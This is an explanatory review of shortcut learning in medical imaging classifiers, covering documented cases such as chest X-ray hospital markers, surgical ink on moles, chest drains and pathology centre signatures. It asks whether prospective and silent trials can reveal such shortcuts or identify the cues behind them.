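# Can prospective trials reveal shortcut learning in medical imaging models?

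## Shortcuts, prospective studies and what it means to reveal a shortcut

Medical imaging models take a picture of the body, such as a chest X-ray or an ultrasound frame, and return a diagnosis or a probability of disease. Most current ones are deep neural networks. Developers fit them to large collections of images with known diagnoses instead of programming them with rules about anatomy, so nobody can be sure in advance which parts of the picture the finished model depends on. Shortcut learning occurs when a model reaches the right answer by relying on something other than the disease.

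*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), for example, describes a classifier that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training images but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise marks specific to each hospital, such as a metal token on the scan, and combined them with that hospital's pneumonia rate.

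Doctors test whether something works by trying it on new patients, and in the strictest trials they assign it at random. Researchers disagree about whether such trials are enough to deal with shortcuts. Some think a sound trial is sufficient evidence. Critics reply that a model using a shortcut will still perform well in a trial if the shortcut works at the trial site, and some conclude that only examining the model itself can settle the question. Part of the disagreement comes from loose use of the words "shortcut", "prospective" and "reveal".

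### How a classifier comes to depend on a cue

A network is trained on images that each have a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". It turns an image *x* into an internal representation, a long list of numbers *z* = *f*(*x*). A final layer multiplies *z* by a table of weights and converts the result into a probability for each label. A loss function, usually cross-entropy, then scores the output. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label, so the loss is about 0.01 if that probability was 99% and about 4.6 if it was 1%. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights in small steps to lower the average loss.

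That procedure can teach the network any pattern of pixels that lowers the loss, whether or not the pattern relates to the lungs. Geirhos and colleagues point out that this kind of training picks any feature sufficient to separate the labels in the dataset, and that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. Adding more data does not reliably help, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

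Their toy example shows the mechanism without medical details. They trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify by position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. It could also have solved the task by shape, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three rules work on pictures with the original arrangement, so testing on such pictures can't show which one the network uses.

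Such test data is called in-distribution, meaning that it comes from the same mix of patients, equipment and habits as the training data. Developers usually obtain it by randomly splitting one collection into training and test sets.

Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut by its results, as a decision rule that does well on in-distribution tests and fails on data that differ systematically from them. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, emphasize causation, describing a shortcut as the use of correlations that predict the label in the training data but have no causal relation to the task. The difference matters for trials when such a correlation holds wherever the model is tested. The model is then using a shortcut by the second definition, but no test has yet shown that it is using one by the first.

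Defining a shortcut by its mechanism is more useful for determining what a trial can detect. A cue is an image feature that is associated with the disease in the data but is not a sign of the disease itself. A shortcut is a model's use of a cue in place of, or alongside, signs of the disease. The cue-disease link is the strength of the association between the two in a given set of patients. A cue is persistent if this link is the same at the trial site as in the training data.

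A shortcut also differs from overfitting, in which a model learns the random noise in its training images. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, stress that the two mechanisms have little in common. In practice, an ordinary test set reveals overfitting but not a shortcut, because an overfitted model performs poorly even on unseen in-distribution images.

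Nearly every study of such models reports three measures. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Unlike the AUC, sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold at which a score counts as positive.

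A hypothetical example shows how well a shortcut can score on sensitivity, specificity and AUC. Hospital A supplies 1,000 X-rays, 300 of them showing pneumonia, and its technicians place a metal token in every image. Hospital B supplies 1,000 X-rays without tokens, 10 of them showing pneumonia. A rule that flags every image with a token identifies 300 of the 310 pneumonia cases (a sensitivity of 97%) and correctly leaves 990 of the 1,690 other patients unflagged (a specificity of 59%). Its AUC is 0.78, although it uses no lung pixels. A random test set from the same 2,000 images will give roughly the same figures. Within hospital A alone, the rule flags every patient, so its AUC is 0.5.

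### In the data, in the representation, in the decision

A correlation between a cue and a disease is a property of the dataset. It makes a shortcut possible, but a particular model may not take it. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 705 studies of large pretrained models in medical use. Their review, *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, distinguishes this correlation from two properties of the model. The first is that the cue (the scanner, the hospital, the patient's sex) can be decoded from the model's internal representation. The second is that the model relies on the cue when it makes a prediction.

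Decoding information from a network does not show that the network relies on it, but people often confuse the two because decoding is easy to test. A researcher freezes the trained network and trains a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal representation to predict, say, which scanner produced the image. If the probe succeeds, the representation contains information about the scanner, but the final layer may give that information little weight.

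In *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025), researchers in Denmark measured the gap between the information a network encodes and the information it uses. They trained a network to recognise which of four standard views a fetal ultrasound image showed (head, abdomen, femur or thorax). A probe on the frozen network then recovered the scanner with an AUC of 0.91 and the hospital with 0.77, although the network had not been trained to predict either. To find out whether the network used this information to classify views, they compared the weights used to predict a view, such as "femur", with the weights used to predict a scanner. Each set of weights points in a direction within the space of representations, and the cosine of the angle between two directions is near zero when the predictions draw on unrelated features. The cosines between view and scanner were consistently low, even in a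 second network that was also trained to predict the scanner and did so with an AUC of 0.997.

The researchers then created a shortcut on purpose. They discarded images until most pictures of each view came from a single machine (700 of 1,000 femur images, for instance) and trained again. This time the cosines rose, most clearly in the network with the additional scanner task. Accuracy at recognising the views was about the same with the full, balanced and biased collections, so it did not reveal the change inside the network. The researchers call the cosine a proxy, which seems right because it compares only the last layer's weights and might partly miss a scanner signal that earlier layers had already blended into the "femur" features.

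Probes can also suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that a probe can assign high importance to age or income merely because they correlate with the outcome. For firmer evidence that a model relies on a cue, Phuntsho and colleagues look to interventions: changing the suspected cue while leaving the clinical content alone, breaking the association between cue and label, or imaging the same tissue under different conditions. Few evaluations of new products do anything like this.

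### From the held-out test set to the randomised trial

Developers nearly always test first on a held-out set, which is in-distribution because they set its images aside at random before training. The next step is a test on images from another hospital, usually called external validation. Phuntsho and colleagues could confirm independent external validation in 173 of their 705 studies (24.5%). Both tests can use existing images.

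A prospective study fixes its plan before collecting data from new patients. In the least intrusive form, the silent study, the model runs on live patients, but nobody treating them sees its output. A separate team later compares the predictions with the actual outcomes. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent trial", "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as names for the same thing. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such evaluations published between 2015 and 2025. Researchers differed widely in how they described these evaluations and why they ran them, and the review found no formal guidelines.

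A randomised trial assigns care with or without the model by chance. This makes the two groups of patients similar on average, but it doesn't change the link between cue and disease at the site. Few AI devices reach this stage. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) summarises a study of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025. The study could link only 2.5% of them to a registered prospective trial and found only three that had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

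For shortcuts, a more advanced type of study does not necessarily test everything that a simpler one does. Phuntsho and colleagues warn that data from patients in a different place may still come from the same scanners, image processing and referral routes as the training data. A silent study in the hospital that supplied the training images brings new patients, but often the same machines and staff habits, so its data may be close to in-distribution. A change of surroundings exposes a cue, and a randomised trial at that hospital may involve less change than a test on old images from a distant clinic.

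Studies also differ in their endpoints. An accuracy endpoint measures how often the model, or a reader who uses it, is right. A care endpoint measures what changes for patients, such as missed cases, time to treatment or survival. A silent study cannot have a care endpoint, because predictions that clinicians never see cannot change care. *AI as an intervention* suggests that the best such a study can do is measure something readily available that correlates with the outcome of interest. Once clinicians see the output, a study can also measure intermediate effects. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a 2026 review of Alzheimer's imaging, proposes measuring changes in decisions, review time, additional investigations and errors with clinical consequences. A randomised trial may use either kind of endpoint, so it does not necessarily measure benefit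 to patients.

### Three senses of "reveal"

The claim that a trial revealed a shortcut may mean that the model performed worse than in earlier tests, that the trial showed the model was using some shortcut cue, or that the trial identified the cue. A silent study from Toronto shows how much these three findings can differ.

The model read kidney ultrasounds of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling caused by poor drainage of urine, and predicted which kidneys would need surgery. On a random fifth of the original collection, it had an AUC of 0.90, a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 69%. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues then ran it silently on 523 kidneys from August to December 2020 (*The silent trial*, 2022). The AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney, giving a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. This was clearly a revelation in the first sense of the word.

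The cause was not clear at first, though. The team suspected that the new patients were younger, that their obstruction was more often on the right side, or that the images had been processed differently. They added age and side to the model, and the AUC moved to 0.51. Then they noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When they converted the new images to JPEG and reloaded them, the AUC rose to 0.85. The silent study supplied the images, but the team found the cause by experimenting with the model and its inputs.

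It is also unclear whether the fault was a shortcut. If all of the training images were JPEGs, as the account suggests, the file format could not have been a cue, because it did not distinguish obstructed kidneys from the others. The model had become dependent on how its input was prepared. Kwong and colleagues themselves refer to dataset drift. A drop in performance could come from a shortcut or from several more ordinary causes, and moving from the first sense to the second requires ruling those out.

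Performance can also hold up on new data. Phuntsho and colleagues describe EAGLE, a model that predicts from pathology slides whether a tumour carries an EGFR mutation. Its AUC was 0.847 on internal data, 0.870 across external centres and 0.890 in a silent study of 197 tumour samples. These figures are evidence that the model doesn't rely on a cue whose link with the mutation breaks down at the new centres. They are not evidence against a cue whose link persists there, because it would have produced the same figures.

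Revealing a shortcut in the third sense requires a candidate cue. For example, a trial can show that a chest drain is the cue only if its staff recorded which patients had a drain, or obtained images with and without it. With such a record, a trial might identify the cue even if its main result did not change, for instance because the model's misses were concentrated among patients without a drain.

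Whether prospective trials can reveal shortcuts therefore depends on whether "reveal" means showing worse performance or identifying the cue responsible. A trial may well show worse performance without being designed to, provided that the link between cue and disease is weaker at the new site. It will seldom identify the cue unless the protocol provides for that. Care endpoints are harder to interpret, because a trial can fail to benefit patients even when the model reads every image correctly, if clinicians ignore it.

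## Documented cases and where each cue comes from

Researchers introduce some cues into medical images when they combine dissimilar collections into one dataset. Hospitals add others through their scanners and routines, and clinicians add more when they draw on a patient's skin or put a tube in the chest. A cue's origin is a good guide to whether it would recur in a prospective trial. A cue that exists only because datasets were combined will usually lose its link with the disease once a model receives images from a single working hospital, but patients there will still have chest drains.

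Researchers found the shortcuts described here by running models on stored or specially prepared images. None were found in a randomised trial.

### Cues from assembling a dataset

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published models that appeared to detect the disease very accurately on chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative images from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a dataset to see what a network would learn from it. Their 408 positive X-rays came from an online repository that collects figures from scientific papers and images from assorted websites. Their 112,120 negative X-rays came from one American hospital, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Any systematic difference between the two sources was therefore a cue that matched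 the diagnosis perfectly.

The researchers used DenseNet-121, a network design that some published COVID-19 models also used. It performed very well on held-out images from the same two sources, but lost half of its predictive performance on a second dataset, from the Valencia region of Spain.

The researchers expected the Valencia dataset to contain fewer cues because a single team had published both its positive and its negative images, all from the same region. Yet a network they trained on it also did well on held-out Valencia images and poorly on the first dataset. The negatives came from one hospital and the positives from several, and the two groups covered different periods, which apparently gave the network enough cues to tell them apart.

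A fall in performance doesn't prove that a model uses a shortcut, as the file-format problem in the Toronto kidney study showed, so DeGrave and colleagues tested other explanations. They tried a smaller network and a logistic regression, which should have coped better with the new images if large networks were too flexible, but both had the same gap in performance. They also tested whether the task had changed, since scientific papers tend to print X-rays with clear signs of disease, while the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests and could include patients whose lungs looked normal. The gap remained when they counted as positive only the Valencia images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

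They also tested the laterality marker, a letter or token that shows which side of the patient is which. Its style differed between the sources, and computer-generated X-rays and maps of influential pixels had drawn their attention to it. They swapped the markers of a positive and a negative X-ray and measured the change in the model's log odds of COVID-19. The log odds rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, multiplying the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected patient, dividing the odds by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. These results come from one pair of images, so they show that a marker can change the model's prediction enormously, but not how often markers did so across the dataset.

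Some cues persisted in the Valencia data. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, and networks could still recognise the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. A model that uses this information can keep part of its score without examining the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of COVID-19 account for only a minority of their models' performance. This assumes that shortcuts caused all of the lost half. That is plausible given the checks they ran, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining half came from cues such as position. They warn that testing on outside data may fail to expose a shortcut, and the same concern applies to a trial at a site where the cue persists.

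Later work suggests that the cues in a dataset depend heavily on how people assembled it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) describes networks that each check for one possible cue, such as image sharpness or contrast. If one of these "detectives" can separate a dataset's COVID-19 images from the others, with an AUC clearly different from 0.5, the dataset contains that cue. The method found sharpness and contrast cues in COVIDx, an early public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. One of the three was BIMCV, the project that also supplied DeGrave and colleagues' Valencia positives. The two studies are compatible because a network that checks for sharpness would not detect a different style of marker, and because DeGrave and colleagues combined the BIMCV positives with negatives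 from another collection.

### Cues from hospitals and their equipment

Even with careful curation, images from two hospitals look different. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained the pneumonia classifier that Geirhos and colleagues later used as an example. The 2018 study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the NIH, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was recorded in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

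A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from those two hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the image, had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined NIH and Mount Sinai images.

The network did no worse in Indiana, where its AUC was 0.815, than at either of the hospitals that supplied its training images. When Zech and colleagues tested it on Mount Sinai images alone, its AUC was 0.805, and on NIH images alone it was 0.733. The fall from the combined figure of 0.931 is therefore not evidence that the network coped badly with an unfamiliar hospital. As in the example of hospitals A and B, the combined figure was high because it came from comparing patients across hospitals, an advantage that disappears within a single hospital. A trial at Mount Sinai alone could have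 exposed the problem, while a trial that pooled patients from both hospitals would probably have reproduced the inflated result. The Indiana estimate is less certain than the others because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia.

Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the cue was linked to disease. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

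| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC on new images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network did on images from the two hospitals. Every unbalanced set also gave a lower score in Indiana than the balanced one. This is better evidence of a shortcut than a single drop in performance on outside data, because differences between Indiana and the other hospitals cannot explain why the gap appeared only when the two hospitals' pneumonia rates differed.

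Metal tokens were a particularly strong sign of the hospital, but removing them would not have solved the problem. A separate network recognised NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays with over 99.9% accuracy. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Zech and colleagues suggest that subtle differences in how hospitals acquire, process and compress images may be responsible.

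A model for use in only one hospital can have the same problem. Mount Sinai used portable scanners both on its wards and in its emergency department, and a network correctly identified which of the two each X-ray came from in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues later learned that the two departments had scanners from different manufacturers, and that the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. They also suggest that a model could treat the use of a portable scanner as evidence of pneumonia, since patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department get portable X-rays, but they did not test this. Their results show that a network can recognise the department, but not that the pneumonia classifier relied on it.

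Several of the same researchers found a more extreme case in hip fractures. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, collected 23,557 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai. They passed the images through Inception-v3, a network already trained on everyday photographs, and fitted a simple classifier to its output. The classifier detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. The same method identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, its manufacturer with 0.98, and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority with 0.79.

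Details of how a hospital handles a patient, such as the scanner used and the urgency of the X-ray, are good predictors of fracture because staff don't decide them at random. For example, someone who cannot stand after a fall is likely to get a more urgent X-ray than someone with years of hip pain. A model given only these kinds of details, and no image, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. Adding the image did not improve its predictions.

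To find out how much the image classifier owed to these cues, Badgeley and colleagues kept the classifier the same and changed the patients they tested it on. They compared the X-rays showing a fracture with X-rays from patients without one who were as similar as possible in other respects, and they made the matching progressively stricter:

| How the researchers chose patients without a fracture | AUC |
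|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Same age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also similar in weight for height, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also similar in scanner, department, priority and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

After the strictest matching, the classifier was no better than chance. Its sensitivity barely changed (75% with random selection and 74% with full matching), but its specificity fell from 77% to 37%, so it flagged most of the matched patients without hip fractures. Matching only on age and sex, the variables researchers are most likely to have, would not have revealed this.

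The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers, which might have hidden fine fractures from the classifier. They also applied the matching test to a different hip fracture model, built in Adelaide by Gale and colleagues, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. Gale's team had used a first network to find the hip joint and then examined that region at much higher resolution. Their labels were also more carefully checked, and their patients came only from emergency departments. Any of these differences might have protected the model from relying on shortcuts. The test was also easier to pass, since the Adelaide data offered fewer variables to match on and those variables had weaker links with fracture. Still, the comparison shows that a model doesn't always depend on a cue that is present in the data.

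A shortcut of this type can also mislead a doctor who uses the model. A radiologist may treat the model's score as new evidence from the image and add it to what they already know about the patient. If the score partly reflects a recent fall, the radiologist counts the fall twice. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with patient data as though the two were independent. The AUC was 0.84, slightly below the 0.86 of a model that received both together.

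In both of these studies the label was a disease, so part of the performance might have come from real signs of that disease. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, removed that ambiguity by choosing labels that a knee X-ray should not reveal. They trained ResNet18, a fairly small standard network, to predict which patients avoid refried beans and which avoid beer. They used images from a large American study of osteoarthritis, more than 25,000 of them according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer.

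*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* (2026) discusses this result alongside networks' tendency to find patterns in random numbers, but Hill and colleagues rule out chance. They link the predictions to several confounding and hidden variables in the images. Candidates include differences in X-ray equipment and the markers that clinical sites use. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. A knee image might also reflect a patient's age, sex and build, all of which could plausibly be associated with drinking beer. These would be features of the patient, not the hospital, so the study belongs only partly among cues from equipment.

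Hill and colleagues conclude that pre-processing cannot simply remove or adjust the features behind the shortcut. InDepthNH's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, which carries the hospital's press release, describes attempts to remove the cues as only marginally successful, because the models would learn other hidden patterns instead. This agrees with what Zech and colleagues found about metal tokens. A hospital that standardises its markers before a trial removes one cue, but the model may still use others.

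### Cues that clinicians leave in the picture

Dermatologists often mark the skin around a suspicious mole with a surgical pen before they photograph or remove it, so marked moles are more likely to be melanomas. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance of a Deep Learning Convolutional Neural Network* (Winkler et al., 2019) tested whether the ink affected a commercially available melanoma classifier. The study compared images of the same 130 moles, 23 of them melanomas, with and without markings.

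Without ink, the classifier had a sensitivity of about 96% and a specificity of about 84%. With ink, it flagged every melanoma but also more than half of the harmless moles, so its specificity fell to about 46%. Cropping the marked images to exclude the ink raised specificity to about 97%.

This design is more convincing than a comparison between hospitals because the mole is the same in both pictures and only the ink differs. However, the experiment included only 23 melanomas, and it shows that the classifier responds to ink without proving where that response came from. Ink probably appeared more often on melanomas in the training images. The problem looked less serious when measured by AUC, which fell only from about 0.97 to 0.92, because ink raised the scores of harmless moles and melanomas alike and left their order mostly intact. A trial in a clinic that marks every mole might therefore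 find a good AUC even though the classifier's results lead to biopsies for many healthy patients.

Rulers are a popular example of the same problem, but the evidence is much weaker than for ink. In the primary source, a short commentary titled *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions*, Narla and colleagues (2018) remark that their algorithm seemed more likely to classify a photograph as malignant if it contained a ruler. They attribute this to the larger share of malignant lesions among the photographs with rulers in their dataset. They report no experiment or figures, so the claim rests on the developers' own observation. It is plausible, because doctors tend to measure the lesions that concern them and because the ink result shows that a classifier can respond to something similar.

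A chest drain is even more closely connected to the disease. In a pneumothorax, air collects between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors may insert a tube to let it out. An X-ray that shows the tube usually comes from a patient who has already been diagnosed. Zech and colleagues noted in 2018 that a model that had learned to look for tubes might wrongly reassure doctors in an emergency department, where patients with a new pneumothorax have not received one yet.

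Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, measured how chest drains affected pneumothorax detection in the NIH chest X-rays. Most of the pneumothorax cases in their test images had a drain. Their model's AUC was about 0.87 overall, but about 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. The overall AUC therefore mainly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already treated.

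The gap does not by itself prove that the model relied on the tube. Doctors often leave a small pneumothorax to heal without a tube, and small ones are harder to see, so the untreated cases might have been more difficult for any reader. Adding or removing the tube in otherwise identical images would separate these explanations. Either explanation is a concern for patients, because the model performs worst on those who still need a diagnosis.

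### Laboratory signatures in pathology foundation models

Most of these results concern networks trained for one task. Many newer systems start from a foundation model, a large network that has learned general features from a huge collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. Developers then train a small classifier on its internal representation. It seemed possible that training on so many varied images would make these models insensitive to which hospital an image came from.

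Laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue in slightly different ways, which gives each laboratory's pathology slides a recognisable appearance. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten foundation models on 2,000 small image patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar representations and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many came from the same centre. Their robustness index is the total number of same-cancer neighbours divided by the total number of same-centre neighbours, so a value below 1 means that the representation groups images more strongly by centre than by cancer type.

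Virchow2 was the only one of the ten models to score above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's representation could identify the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with only 83%.

As the fetal ultrasound experiment showed, a network can encode the scanner without using it, so De Jong and colleagues looked at the errors. They classified each patch by its nearest neighbours and, when the result was wrong, checked which centre the misleading neighbours came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. The share was higher in all ten models, which shows that the centre contributed to the errors, and it exceeded 95% for the closest misleading neighbours in Phikon-v2.

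In a later, larger study, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) introduced PathoROB, a set of tests covering 28 types of tissue or disease from 34 medical centres. They found weaknesses in all 20 foundation models they tested. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, reports that the centre could be identified from the models' features with 88% to 98% accuracy. The institute also describes a clearly malignant patch that a classifier confidently labelled as normal because it had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), the models scored between 0.463 and 0.877 on PathoROB's version of the robustness index, and those with more training data tended to do better.

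Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026), in *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, controlled the link between cue and disease, much as Zech and colleagues had done for pneumonia. They used six foundation models and four whole-slide diagnostic tasks, each with slides from two centres. They measured the link with Cramér's *V*, which for two diagnoses and two centres is the square root of χ²/*M*, where *M* is the number of training slides and χ² measures how far the combinations of diagnosis and centre depart from chance. With equal numbers of slides from each diagnosis and each centre, *V* = 0.5 means that one centre supplied 75% of the malignant slides and 25% of the benign ones. At *V* = 1, each diagnosis comes from only one centre, as in the COVID-19 datasets.

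They trained classifiers at five values of *V* from 0 to 1, always with the same number of slides, and tested them on slides with no link between centre and diagnosis. Accuracy fell as *V* rose, across models and datasets. CONCH and KEEP, two models trained on text as well as images, held up well on one of the breast cancer tasks even when the link was strong, but most other combinations of model and task lost substantial accuracy. Because the test slides stayed the same, a general difficulty with unfamiliar images cannot explain this pattern.

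Correcting the problem after training has had mixed results. Kömen and colleagues report that choosing more robust models and adjusting their output considerably reduced the risk of serious errors but didn't eliminate it. Carretero and colleagues tried ComBat, a statistical method that shifts and rescales features to make those from different centres more alike. Combined accuracy and robustness got worse in 34 of 48 comparisons and improved in 14, possibly because the correction discarded useful information about the tissue. They tried only ComBat, so their result doesn't contradict that of Kömen and colleagues, but it suggests that assuming a standard correction has removed the cue is risky.

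Other evidence favours foundation models. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, altered slides in eleven realistic ways and found that twelve pathology foundation models withstood the changes better than older networks. The largest models had no clear advantage over medium-sized ones. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* (2026) describes controlled staining and scanning experiments on soft tissue tumours, in which UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training slides included a few with varied stains.

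These findings are compatible with those of Carretero and colleagues. A model may give stable predictions when the stain changes if its classifier was trained on data in which stain and diagnosis were unrelated, but the same model may supply a shortcut if the training data link them. A better foundation model reduces the risk, but the developer who trains the final classifier can reintroduce it with a few hundred badly balanced slides.

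### Which cues a new hospital would share

The table lists how researchers exposed each cue and whether the cue is likely to appear, with a similar link to the disease, at a hospital that adopts the model. The last column is a judgement based on where the cue comes from, since none of these studies followed a model into routine use.

| Case | Cue | Origin | How researchers exposed it | Expected at an adopting hospital? |
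|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 on chest X-rays, DeGrave and colleagues | Marker style, annotations, patient position | Positive and negative images from different sources | Outside data, then swapped markers | Marker style: no. Position or sex: possibly |
| Pneumonia on chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues | Hospital identity | Pooling hospitals with different pneumonia rates | Outside data, tests within each hospital, varied pneumonia rates | Not in a single hospital. Yes if a trial pools the original hospitals |
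| Portable chest X-rays, Zech and colleagues | Department and scanner type | Hospital routine | Network recognised the department; reliance not tested | Likely at the original hospital. Elsewhere it depends on who gets a portable X-ray |
| Hip fracture, Badgeley and colleagues | Scanner, priority, patient symptoms | Equipment and triage | Matching patients with and without fractures | Likely at the original hospital, and partly elsewhere |
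| Beans and beer on knee X-rays, Hill and colleagues | Mixture that the researchers could not fully remove | Site, equipment and possibly patient traits | Labels with no plausible basis in the image | Unclear |
| Melanoma, Winkler and colleagues | Surgical ink | Doctor's suspicion | Same moles with and without ink | Yes, where doctors mark suspicious moles before taking the picture |
| Skin cancer, Narla and colleagues | Ruler | Doctor's wish to measure a worrying lesion | Informal observation by the developers | Yes, where doctors measure mainly suspicious lesions |
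| Pneumothorax, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | Chest drain | Treatment after diagnosis | Separate results with and without a drain | Yes on wards. Rarely before treatment in an emergency department |
| Cancer on pathology slides, Kömen and colleagues and Carretero and colleagues | Appearance of a laboratory's slides | Cutting, staining and scanning | Comparing representations, then varying the link between centre and diagnosis | At the training centres, if the same types of patient go there. Not usually at a new centre |

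## The view that a sound trial is enough

A hospital that adopts a pneumothorax model will have patients with chest drains, just as the hospitals that supplied the training images did. Some philosophers and clinicians think that if the model does well in a trial there, the hospital has all the evidence it needs, and nobody has to find out whether the model was responding to lungs or to drains. They claim that a harmful shortcut would lead to poor results in the trial and that a harmless one doesn't matter, so the trial doesn't have to identify the shortcut.

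Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this the Validation View. It holds that a clinician may use the output of a black-box model, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, if the model has passed the tests of safety and reliability that apply to drugs and medical devices. Holm contrasts this with the Explanation View, which also requires an explanation of why the model produced that output. Supporters of the Validation View point out that doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism is still unknown after decades of research, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs help.

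### Why testing might be a better guide than theory

Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits the philosopher Alex John London with first stating this position, in 2019. According to London, people want explanations because they expect experts to justify their advice from knowledge of causes. An engineer who designs a bridge can work out how its materials will behave under load and explain each choice. Doctors rarely have such complete knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium as a mood stabiliser for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain.

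London then argues that medical theories are often wrong, and that trusting them has harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed this was false. Researchers stopped a trial of high-dose beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer early because those who took it developed the disease, and died, more often than the control group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved, and half of those that reach phase III, the large late-stage trials, fail there.

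Doctors' reasoning isn't transparent either. Their patients often differ from the people in trials, so doctors adjust for age or other illnesses using associations they may not be able to put into words. Researchers can at least measure a computer model's accuracy and improve it. London concludes that when causes are only partly understood, careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation, and that a blanket preference for simpler, less accurate models would lead to missed diagnoses and unnecessary tests.

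These examples strongly support the view that an explanation cannot replace a trial. They are weaker support for the claim that a trial makes an explanation unnecessary, because in each of them the trial corrected the theory. A model that relies on a shortcut could instead do well in a trial, and knowing how it works would be the reason to doubt the result.

Evidence-based medicine, which ranks types of medical evidence by how well they resist bias, has a place for such knowledge. In Grote's account, randomised trials rank highest and expert opinion lowest, while laboratory findings about mechanisms count only as indirect evidence that a treatment works. If an explanation of a model is like a finding about a drug's mechanism, it is valuable only when it leads to something else, such as better performance or well-placed trust. However, Grote notes that evidence-based medicine accepts evidence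 about mechanisms when there is no clinical evidence. That exception could matter a great deal for imaging models, since few of the devices authorised in the United States have a registered prospective trial.

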